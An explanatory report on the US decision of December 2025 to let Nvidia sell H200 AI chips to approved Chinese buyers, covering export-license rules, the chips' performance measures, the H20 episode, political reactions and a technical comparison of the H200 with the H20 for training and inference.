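# The December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China

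## Chips, export licenses and US policy before December 2025

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, and that the US government would take 25 percent of the sales. Until then US export rules had kept the H200 out of China. The announcement reversed part of a policy that two administrations had built since 2022. The year that followed brought a new license rule in January 2026, a tariff to collect the 25 percent, bills in Congress, and Chinese government limits on what Chinese companies could buy.

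### What an AI chip does

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. To run the model, a computer repeatedly multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the input and adds up the results. Graphics processors, which Nvidia first built for video games, can do thousands of these multiplications at once, so they became the standard hardware for AI.

Training means finding good weights for a model. The developer runs huge amounts of data through the model in batches, and after each batch the chips adjust the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Each time a chip fetches some weights from memory, it applies them to a whole batch of data, so the chip's arithmetic speed usually limits training. The links between chips also matter, because a large training run uses thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results.

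Inference means running the finished model for users. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each new token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again. It does little arithmetic with each number it reads, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can read its attached memory.

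Suppose a model's weights fill 70 gigabytes and the chip reads 3,500 gigabytes per second. The chip can then read the full set of weights 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 50 tokens a second. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would double that rate, while doubling its arithmetic speed would not help that user. Operators soften the problem by serving many users with each pass through memory, which makes arithmetic speed matter again. Training no longer depends only on arithmetic either, because developers now have models write many trial answers and reward the good ones, which takes a good deal of inference. Still, a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory, such as Nvidia's main product for China in 2024, can be mediocre for training and very useful for inference.

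### How a US export license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the US export rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it this authority. BIS keeps a list of controlled items and specifies which destinations require a license. Nvidia's chips are made in Asia, mainly in Taiwan, but US controls can still apply to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the controls extend to foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal amount of US content.

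An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license to send a particular item to a particular buyer for a stated use. BIS reviews the item, the use and the reliability of everyone involved, including any intelligence on them. *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a part of the export regulations, sets the timetable. Within nine days, BIS must act on the application or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats silence as no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board under the commerce secretary, and finally to the president. The process should end within 90 days, not counting certain delays, such as the time BIS spends checking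 on a foreign buyer. BIS can also revoke a license later without notice. All the officials who decide on applications serve under the president, and Congress has no vote on an ordinary license for China.

The outcome of most applications depends on the license policy BIS has already set for that type of good and destination. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is some special reason to approve. Chip sale bans reported in the press are normally presumptions of denial. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the license requirement together with this presumption as the "true mechanism" of such a prohibition. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers regard the policy as "effectively barring" exports.

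In October 2023 BIS clarified that officials may still consider and approve individual license applications under a presumption of denial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS can also replace the presumption with a softer policy by issuing a new rule. An administration could therefore allow a barred chip into China without a new law.

### How the rules measure a chip

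To decide which chips need a license, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count each step as two operations. In practice, TPP is therefore the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips generally work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length puts the different speeds on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit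 numbers gives a TPP of 4,800, as does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. BIS disregards the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip skips zeros.

A TPP of 4,800 puts a chip in the most tightly controlled class. Below that line, BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data center chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of about 6.7. This is above the limit of 5.92 that applies from a TPP of 1,600 upward, so the chip falls into the same class as one with a TPP of 4,800. If the chip had the same TPP but an area of 800 square millimeters, its density would be 2.5, which at that TPP is low enough to escape control under this entry entirely. The density test makes it harder to get around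 the rules by combining large numbers of small, efficient chips.

Neither number measures how fast the processor reads its memory.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The US government first restricted Nvidia's best data center chips, the A100 and the H100, in August 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule that October. BIS argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that AI models trained on advanced chips could help design and use weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS was thus mainly concerned with training and had chosen its limits accordingly.

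The 2022 rule set limits based on both a chip's processing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. To get under the limits, Nvidia reduced the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection speed test with one for performance density, the National Law Review reported. The A800 and H800 then needed licenses under a presumption of denial. BIS said it wanted to catch chips below the old limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily.

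A month later Nvidia announced three more chips for China. The most important was the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores, which the Congressional Research Service describes as "optimized for AI inference and memory bandwidth". The 2023 rule restricted chips by their processing power, not their memory speed, so Nvidia could legally sell the H20 in China by reducing its processing power and keeping its fast memory. The Biden administration did not object in principle to such sales. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" while keeping their top products from China (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

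BIS wrote the 2023 rule to limit training, and the H20 was much weaker than the H100 for that purpose, so it would be too harsh to call the rule a failure for allowing the H20. But the rule left open how much the United States should care about China's use of chips for inference, and meanwhile Nvidia was selling billions of dollars' worth of H20s.

### The H20's ban and release in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to send the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). This made memory bandwidth a ground for export control. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended that month, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that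 it no longer expected to use.

The ban lasted about three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the administration, including in meetings at the White House, and in July it assured the company that it could resume sales. Nvidia said the licenses followed in August. Unusually, the government expected to receive 15 percent of the revenue. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, got similar terms for its MI308 chip.

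Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon presented the arrangement as a model for other companies selling sensitive technology, Fortune (2025) reported. But it had not been written into law. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in late August that officials had said they expected the payment but had published no regulation to enforce it, and the company's annual report shows that they still had not done so six months later. The payment also appeared to conflict with a federal law that forbids BIS to charge for considering export licenses.

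In the end there was little to collect. According to Fortune (2025), Kress thought in August that Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, but they were not. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had raised security concerns about the H20 in July, just as Washington was clearing it for export. In September the regulator effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, and a separate agency announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of an earlier antitrust approval. Two sources told Reuters that Beijing had pressed Chinese technology companies to avoid the H20 and other downgraded chips (*US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, 2025).

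It is less clear why Beijing turned away a chip that Chinese companies had been buying in quantity. The Congressional Research Service suggested that China might be using its stated security worries as leverage to extract technical disclosures or get access to better chips. The refusal also fits China's long-standing policy of technological self-reliance, because every H20 sold is an order that Huawei or another domestic chipmaker does not get. These explanations could both be true, but Beijing would be expected to accept a chip better than the H20 if it was bargaining for one, and might well refuse it if it was protecting its own industry.

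### The position in early December 2025

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed on a one-year truce in their countries' trade war. Trump said afterwards that they had talked about chips, but not about Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed Hopper. The H100, H200 and H20 are Hopper chips. The truce did not change the license policy for AI chips, and Blackwell data center chips stayed barred. Reuters, citing a person familiar with the discussions, reported that Trump refused to permit their export.

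The H200 was also off limits, because its TPP was far above 4,800 and BIS reviewed applications to export it to China under a presumption of denial. That left the H20 as the most advanced AI chip that Nvidia could legally sell there, but hardly anyone was buying it. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), on 19 November, Kress put H20 sales for the quarter at approximately $50 million, about 1 percent of sales in the quarter of the April ban. Kress said large orders had "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition within China.

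In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's revenue under the August licenses was about $60 million, so a full 15 percent payment would have brought the US government about $9 million. Nvidia concluded in its annual report that it could not then offer a competitive data center chip that both the US and Chinese governments would approve. Its November forecast of $65 billion in total revenue for the next quarter had already assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China.

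## The announcement of 8 December 2025

### The terms of the post

Trump announced the decision on his social network, Truth Social, at 4:29 p.m. Washington time on Monday, 8 December 2025. In a post of fewer than 200 words, he told the public what his officials would do next, but no new regulation came with it. The presumption of denial therefore still applied to the H200 until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy in January 2026.

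He wrote that Nvidia could ship the H200 "to approved customers in China, and other Countries". He did not name the other countries. The word "approved" implied that Nvidia would still need permission for each buyer. The same day, the Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department planned to grant licenses.

Trump's announcement covered the payment in one sentence: "$25% will be paid to the United States of America." A White House official confirmed to Reuters that Trump meant 25 percent, up from the 15 percent that the government had expected on the H20 since August. Trump did not specify what the 25 percent was a share of. The Chinese business outlet Caixin took it to be a share of sales proceeds, in *Nvidia Welcomes U.S. Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Reuters also described a fee on sales, which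 fits the August arrangement. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Feds Bust Ring Smuggling Next-Gen Chips To China*, however, described it as a share of profits. If Nvidia sold a chip for $30,000 and made a $20,000 profit, the government would get $7,500 from a share of sales or $5,000 from a share of profits.

Trump also wrote that Nvidia's American customers were already moving ahead with Blackwell chips and would soon have Rubin, the generation due in 2026, "neither of which are part of this deal". Chinese buyers would get a chip one generation behind the newest that American companies were installing, and two behind once Rubin went on sale.

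Trump said "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies. He didn't name any of their products, so the Commerce Department still had to work out which AMD or Intel chips were comparable to the H200.

Trump also blamed the Biden administration for making American companies spend billions of dollars on "degraded" products "that nobody wanted". Chinese companies had bought the H20 in large numbers until his administration stopped the sales in April, though by December almost nobody in China wanted it.

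Trump opened the post by saying that he had informed Xi Jinping of the decision and that "President Xi responded positively!" He did not say when they had communicated or whether Xi had agreed to anything. Xi's view mattered a great deal because Beijing had rejected the H20.

### What Trump left undefined

Trump wrote that the Commerce Department was "finalizing the details" but did not explain who would approve the customers. Nvidia said in a statement that the department would vet them. Trump did not mention the other departments that ordinarily review license applications.

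He did not say how many chips could be sold either, and he gave no conditions beyond the general promise about national security. The number matters because it could determine whether the chips serve a few companies' chatbots or supply the whole Chinese industry.

Elizabeth Warren and six other Democratic senators asked about these gaps in a 12 December letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. They asked how many H200s the administration would approve and over what period, and how it would ensure that American buyers came first if the chips ran short. They also asked whether Lutnick would approve a license for DeepSeek. His answer would help show what "approved customers" meant, because DeepSeek is a commercial company and a US official had told Reuters in June that it was helping China's military.

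The legal form of the payment was just as unclear, and the senators asked Lutnick which statutes would authorize it. Some experts doubted that the payment was lawful, according to the New York Times newsletter DealBook (Sorkin 2025, *Nvidia's China Lobbying Wins Big. But the True Payoff is Less Certain*). A White House official told Reuters that the government would collect the money as an import tax when the chips entered the United States from Taiwan, where they are made. US officials would inspect the chips before they went on to China. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff, Axios reported (*Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips*, 2026).

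### What officials and Nvidia said openly

Most of what was reported about the deliberations came from anonymous sources, but on-the-record statements establish that Trump made the decision himself and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued for it in person.

Lutnick confirmed on 24 November that the H200 was under discussion. He told Bloomberg Television that the decision "sits right on the desk of Donald Trump", according to Transport Topics' *Trump Reviews Nvidia's Bid to Sell Chips to China*. The United States could sell China "some chips" and keep it using American technology, he said, or it could withhold its best chips and "compete in the AI race ourselves". He did not say which he preferred, but he acknowledged that Huang had good reasons for wanting the sales.

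Huang's public argument was more about software developers than revenue. "We need to be in China to win their developers," he said in October (Combs, 2025, *Trump to decide if China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip*). Programmers who learn to build AI on Nvidia chips tend to stay with Nvidia's software, while those who learn on Huawei's would strengthen a rival. Lutnick later told CNBC that Huang had made this case to Trump and that the two had discussed the sales "more than a dozen times", according to Asianet Newsable.

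One of those conversations took place on 3 December, when Huang saw Trump and then met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors. He told reporters that he supported export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first. But he said Nvidia could not "degrade the chips that we sell to China" because the Chinese would not accept them (Brown 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). This was an argument for the H200, an older chip that Nvidia had not cut down for China, unlike the H20. Trump's post also called the earlier products "degraded".

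Huang said that day that he was unsure whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the H200, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025).

Some senators objected to Huang's role as well as to the sales. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, skipped the meeting and told reporters that he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source". Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Huang was lobbying Republicans in secret and wanted him to testify in public. She and Senator Andy Kim wrote to Lutnick the same day to oppose H200 sales. In the letter of 12 December, the seven senators cited reports of a "charm offensive" that included a donation to Trump's ballroom project, and wrote of an "appearance of corruption". They offered no evidence that the donation had influenced the decision. The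 senators also asked whether there had been any interagency process and what position each department had taken.

### What the anonymous accounts add

The Decoder's *Trump advisers block plan to ease Nvidia chip exports to China* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, about an earlier attempt to allow sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips. Before Trump met Xi on 30 October, Huang had been pressing for permission to sell these chips in China, and Trump planned to raise the request with Xi. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials warned that the chips would strengthen China's AI data centers and could be used against the United States. Trump dropped the subject after nearly all of his top advisers opposed it.

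Within about three weeks officials were discussing the H200 instead. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Floats Idea of Selling Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025) reported the talks on 21 November, and its sources stressed that the sale might never happen. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, both came to support the idea. The two men thought the H200 would let Nvidia compete with Huawei in China without putting China ahead of the United States in AI. The Journal named Rubio as an opponent of the Blackwell sale but did not give his view of the H200.

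Bloomberg's *Trump's Reprieve for Nvidia's H200 Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) gives the fullest account of the options, based on one person familiar with the deliberations. They ranged from exporting no AI chips to China to allowing all exports, so that American chips would flood the Chinese market and overwhelm Huawei. Officials considered the views of national security hawks, and Trump settled on selling the H200 while keeping the latest chips for American customers. The source estimated that this left Chinese buyers with access to chips 18 months behind those available to American buyers.

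The administration wanted to avoid both a complete ban and unrestricted sales. Officials feared that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters. Unrestricted sales would have included Blackwell chips, which Trump's advisers had just opposed selling. The H20, a middle option, was already legal to sell, but Beijing had rejected it. Some in the White House saw that rejection as a win for Nvidia's Chinese competitors and started looking for another plan, Albergotti (2025) reported for Semafor in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. They hoped the H200 would be powerful enough for Beijing to accept.

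The H200 had to be good enough for Chinese buyers to want but old enough for hawks in Washington to accept. Nvidia's existing range offered few other candidates, since the H100 was slightly older and anything newer was Blackwell.

Bloomberg's source also said that Huawei's progress had made the sale seem less risky. White House officials had concluded that CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links many of its Ascend chips, performed as well as NVL72, an Nvidia system built from Blackwell chips. They also believed that Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026. In June the US government had estimated that Huawei would make only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025.

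Outside experts dispute the comparison with Huawei, which is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the account. If Huawei could already match a Blackwell system, keeping Blackwell out of China would leave American companies 18 months ahead in Nvidia chips but not in the computing power they could buy. If Huawei could not match it, the H200 would give Chinese companies something they could not get at home, and the sale would carry more risk than officials had concluded. An estimate of Huawei's output could still support the decision even without the comparison, because a company able to make millions of adequate chips would soon meet the demand Nvidia left unmet.

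The general reasoning is better supported than these figures. The Journal, Reuters and Semafor all described the H200 as a compromise, though their unnamed sources may overlap with Bloomberg's. According to Tom's Hardware, the White House spokesman Kush Desai spoke on the record only of securing "the dominance of the American tech stack" without compromising national security. The tech stack is the chips and software on which developers build AI.

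The decision was probably not part of a bargain with Beijing. Trump's post mentioned no Chinese concession, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that he did not seem to have received one. He had secured the October trade truce without offering chips. He may still have hoped for goodwill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, noted that the two governments were still settling details of Chinese rare earth licenses and that China had yet to buy all the American farm goods it had promised.

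### The smuggling case

On the afternoon of the announcement, federal prosecutors in Houston made public a case against people accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China. The list of participants for the prosecutors' press conference, *Operation Gatekeeper* (2025), is dated 8 December, though some reports gave the date as Tuesday 9 December. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the Justice Department announced the case less than an hour before Trump's post.

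The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the two chips. That is more than three times what Nvidia earned from legal H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in transfers from China to help fund the scheme.

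Prosecutors also charged two men whom agents had arrested on 28 November and 3 December. According to the complaint against one of them, middlemen bought Nvidia chips by claiming that the customers were in the United States or in countries for which no license was needed. Workers at American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. These were allegations at the time, and neither man had been convicted.

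Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney for the Southern District of Texas, called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" and "integral to modern military applications". He added that the country that controlled the chips would control AI technology, and through it the future. His office described their export to China as "strictly prohibited". This slightly overstated the law, since a presumption of denial is not an absolute ban.

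Critics quickly compared Ganjei's words with Trump's. The seven senators wrote that the decision had come "just hours after" the Justice Department warned about the same chips, and they asked Lutnick whether he agreed with the department's statements. The Washington Times (2025) also reported the two events together and wrote that the Chinese military was to use the smuggled chips. The Justice Department's release does not support that claim. It states that the chips have both civilian and military uses, and it mentions a Chinese AI company and a Hong Kong logistics company but no military buyer.

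Prosecuting people who export a product without a license is legally consistent with granting licenses to others. Licensing also lets the government know who the buyer is, which smugglers try to hide. The timing looks like a coincidence, because the guilty pleas and arrests all came before the post. Ganjei's argument is harder to reconcile with the new policy, because he was warning about China having the chips, however it obtained them. BIS enforcement agents helped investigate the smugglers, and one took part in the press conference, while BIS licensing officials were about to handle applications to sell China the H200.

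### The first reactions

Nvidia told Reuters that offering the H200 to commercial customers vetted by the Commerce Department "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America". Asked about smuggling, a company spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the export system was "rigorous and comprehensive" and that Nvidia would work with the government to prevent the smuggling of second-hand chips.

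Investors reacted mildly. Nvidia's shares had already risen during Monday's trading, after Semafor reported that approval was coming. After the post, they rose from $185.50 to $187.30, or about 1 percent, according to investingLive, while Reuters put the after-hours rise at 2 percent. Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025) reported that they closed down 0.3 percent on Tuesday. Sebastien Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, expected some extra revenue that fiscal year but would not raise his long-term estimates until there was evidence of Chinese orders.

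The small movement in Nvidia's share price does not prove that investors expected few sales. They had known about the talks for more than two weeks, so the price may already have reflected some chance of approval. *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* (Boak, 2025) also puts Nvidia's value at about $4.5 trillion, which a few billion dollars of extra revenue would not change much. Still, Huang had estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2025, and if investors had been confident that Nvidia would regain most of it, they would probably have pushed the shares up further.

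The Chinese government was noncommittal. At the foreign ministry's press conference on 9 December, a Bloomberg reporter asked whether China would allow companies to buy the H200, and whether and when Trump and Xi had communicated about it. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the ministry had "noticed the reports" and that China always advocated "mutual benefit through cooperation" with the United States. According to the transcript (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), he said nothing more on the subject and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of Xi's response.

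The Financial Times reported the same day that Chinese regulators were preparing to limit purchases. By Friday Sacks, who had backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei, doubted the plan would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, citing news reports (Bloomberg, *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025).

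## How the H200 compares with the H20

The H200 and the H20 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation and differ mostly in computing speed. The H200 calculates almost seven times as fast, but its memory is only 20 percent faster and its links to other chips are no faster. How much a Chinese company would gain from the H200 therefore depends on how it uses the chip.

### The specifications

AI chips can work with numbers of different lengths. BF16 is a 16-bit format that most developers still used for training in 2025. FP8 is an 8-bit format that is less precise but runs twice as fast on these two chips.

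| | H20 | H200 | H200 relative to H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 6.7 times |
| BF16 speed (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989 | 6.7 times |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 1.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 1.2 times |
| Links to other chips (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | the same |

The speeds in the table are for dense data, without the gain from skipping zeros, which the export rules also disregard. Nvidia's H200 page advertises sparse speeds, which include that gain and are twice as high (3,958 for FP8 and 1,979 for BF16). The research firm SemiAnalysis lists the dense speeds in *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the H200 at "13x" the H20's computing performance, but it divides the H200's sparse speed by the H20's dense speed. The ratio of the two dense speeds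 is 6.7.

The H20's figures are less official because they come from the trade press. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer could not find a datasheet and was told to contact the sales team. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* agree on the speed and memory of the original 96 GB version. In *NVIDIA H20 & RTX PRO Drive China's AI Chip Market*, TrendForce expected H20 sales in 2025 to raise demand for HBM3e, the newer type of memory that the H200 uses, so some later H20s may have better memory that is closer to the H200's.

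### The TPP calculation

Multiplying each chip's FP8 speed by 8 bits gives its total processing performance (TPP):

H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

15,832 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 6.7

The BF16 speeds give nearly the same scores (989 × 16 = 15,824 and 148 × 16 = 2,368). The South China Morning Post reported that the investment research firm Bernstein also calculated 15,832 for the H200. The H200's score is more than three times the export rules' main limit of 4,800, while the H20's is about half the limit.

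Other published ratios are slightly lower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at "over six times" the H20's. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, puts the ratio at "almost 6x", although the speeds it uses for the two chips, 1,979 and 296, also give a ratio of 6.7.

Since TPP ignores memory, a shipment of H200s looks much bigger by TPP than by the other measures:

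| Measure | H20s needed to match 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|
| TPP | about 669,000 |
| Memory size | about 147,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 120,000 |
| Link speed | 100,000 |

The Institute for Progress estimated that 1.46 million H20s would be in use by the end of 2025. About 218,000 H200s could do as much arithmetic as all of those H20s combined, but would have only 18 percent as much memory bandwidth.

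### Reading prompts and writing answers

A chatbot handles a request in two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt, applying each weight it fetches to all the prompt's tokens at once. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

The number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte from memory helps show which stage it suits. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on serving language models, puts this at 74 for the H20 (296 trillion operations per second divided by 4.0 trillion bytes per second). The same division gives about 412 for the H200. If a task needs fewer than 74 operations per byte, memory speed limits both chips, and the H200 is only 1.2 times as fast. The H200 is 6.7 times as fast on tasks that need more than 412, where both chips are limited by how quickly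 they can do arithmetic. Between those two points, the H200's advantage grows steadily, and at 200 operations per byte it is about 3.2 times as fast.

*HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) estimates that a chip's arithmetic speed becomes the limit on processing a prompt once the prompt is longer than about 1,000 tokens. In its tests of four language models on an Nvidia A100, processing prompts of about 4,000 tokens (the prefill stage) left roughly 97 percent of the chip's memory bandwidth idle. The H20's fast memory is therefore little help in processing a long document.

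Decode does few operations per byte read from memory. For a single user, the chip does about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, which is two per byte with 8-bit weights. Serving 37 users at once would raise this to 74, above which the H200's lead over the H20 would start to grow. But this calculation counts only the weights. The chip also has to read the KV cache, the stored data about each user's conversation, which users generally cannot share, and this keeps the number of operations per byte down. *Think Before You Grid-Search* analyzes a DeepSeek-style model on 16 H20s and concludes that decode stays below 74 operations per byte at realistic numbers of users.

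Suppose one user sends a 10,000-token prompt to a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights and gets a 500-token answer. Reading the prompt takes about 1.4 quadrillion operations (2 × 70 billion × 10,000). At peak speed, that takes 0.7 seconds on an H200 and 4.7 seconds on an H20. To write the answer, the chip reads 70 GB of weights 500 times, which takes 7.3 seconds on the H200 and 8.8 on the H20. The whole request takes about 8 seconds on the H200 and 13.5 on the H20. With a 100,000-token prompt, it would take about 14 seconds on the H200 and 56 on the H20. Real times would be longer, partly because these estimates leave out the work of comparing the prompt's tokens with one another, which grows with the square of the prompt's length. Still, the H20 is nearly as fast as the H200 for a short chat but much slower for an AI agent that has to read a large body of code.

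The H200's larger memory gives it an advantage beyond its higher bandwidth. The 70 GB model leaves 26 GB free on an H20 and 71 GB on an H200, so the H200 has room for about 2.7 times as many users' conversations. Nvidia's comparison of the H200 with the older H100 shows that extra memory can increase output. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed, and the H200's memory is 1.4 times as fast, yet Nvidia got 1.9 times the output from the H200 on the language model Llama 2 70B, running 32 requests at once on the H200 and only eight on the H100.

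The H20 was nonetheless a strong chip for decode from the start. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. That fits the H20, whose memory is 19 percent faster than the H100's. The H20 was also cheaper than the H200. Wccftech put its price at around $12,000, while *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H200 at $30,000 to $35,000. At those prices, a dollar spent on H200s buys about two and a half times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on H20s, but less than half as much memory bandwidth.

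A Chinese operator that already has H20s could in principle buy a modest number of H200s to process long prompts and use its H20s to generate the answers. Each H200 would process prompts as fast as six or seven H20s. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) proposes sending long prompts to a cluster of faster chips, which process them and pass the resulting KV cache over an ordinary network to other chips that generate the answers. Short prompts are processed on the same chips that generate the answers, because moving their data would take more time than it saved.

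### A training run of fixed size

Training speed is mostly limited by arithmetic, so the gap between the chips in training is close to the full factor of 6.7. A common rule is that a training run takes six operations per weight for each token in the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks this down into two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weight afterwards.

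Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data. The run needs 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 6 × 10²⁴. No chip keeps up its peak speed throughout, so assume that each one achieves 40 percent of its BF16 peak, and that the developer wants to finish in 90 days:

H200: 6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 1,950 chips

H20: 6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (148 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 13,000 chips

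At the prices above, the H200s would cost about $63 million and the H20s about $156 million, before servers and networking. With 2,000 chips, a developer would need 88 days using H200s or about 19 months using H20s.

The 40 percent is the minimum that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for, but results vary a lot. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56 percent on H100s, which have the same peak speed as the H200. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 percent for the main training stage on newer B300 chips. The run would take about 1,400 H200s at 56 percent and about 3,700 at 21 percent.

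The ratio of 6.7 assumes that both chips reach the same utilization, but the H20's might be higher. Its arithmetic is slow relative to its memory and links, so it should spend less time waiting for data. If the H20 reached 56 percent utilization and the H200 reached 40 percent, the developer would still need 9,300 H20s, or 4.8 for every H200. But an H20 cluster has to be several times larger, and larger clusters lose more time to communication between chips.

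The H20 does almost as well as the H200 on one part of modern training, the writing of trial answers.

### The gap to Blackwell and Rubin

By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin. Nvidia reported that racks of Rubin chips were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and other cloud companies. The table compares the H200 with Rubin and with the B300, the top chip of the Blackwell generation, again at dense speeds.

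| | H200 | B300 (Blackwell) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| BF16 speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| Memory | 141 GB | about 260 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |

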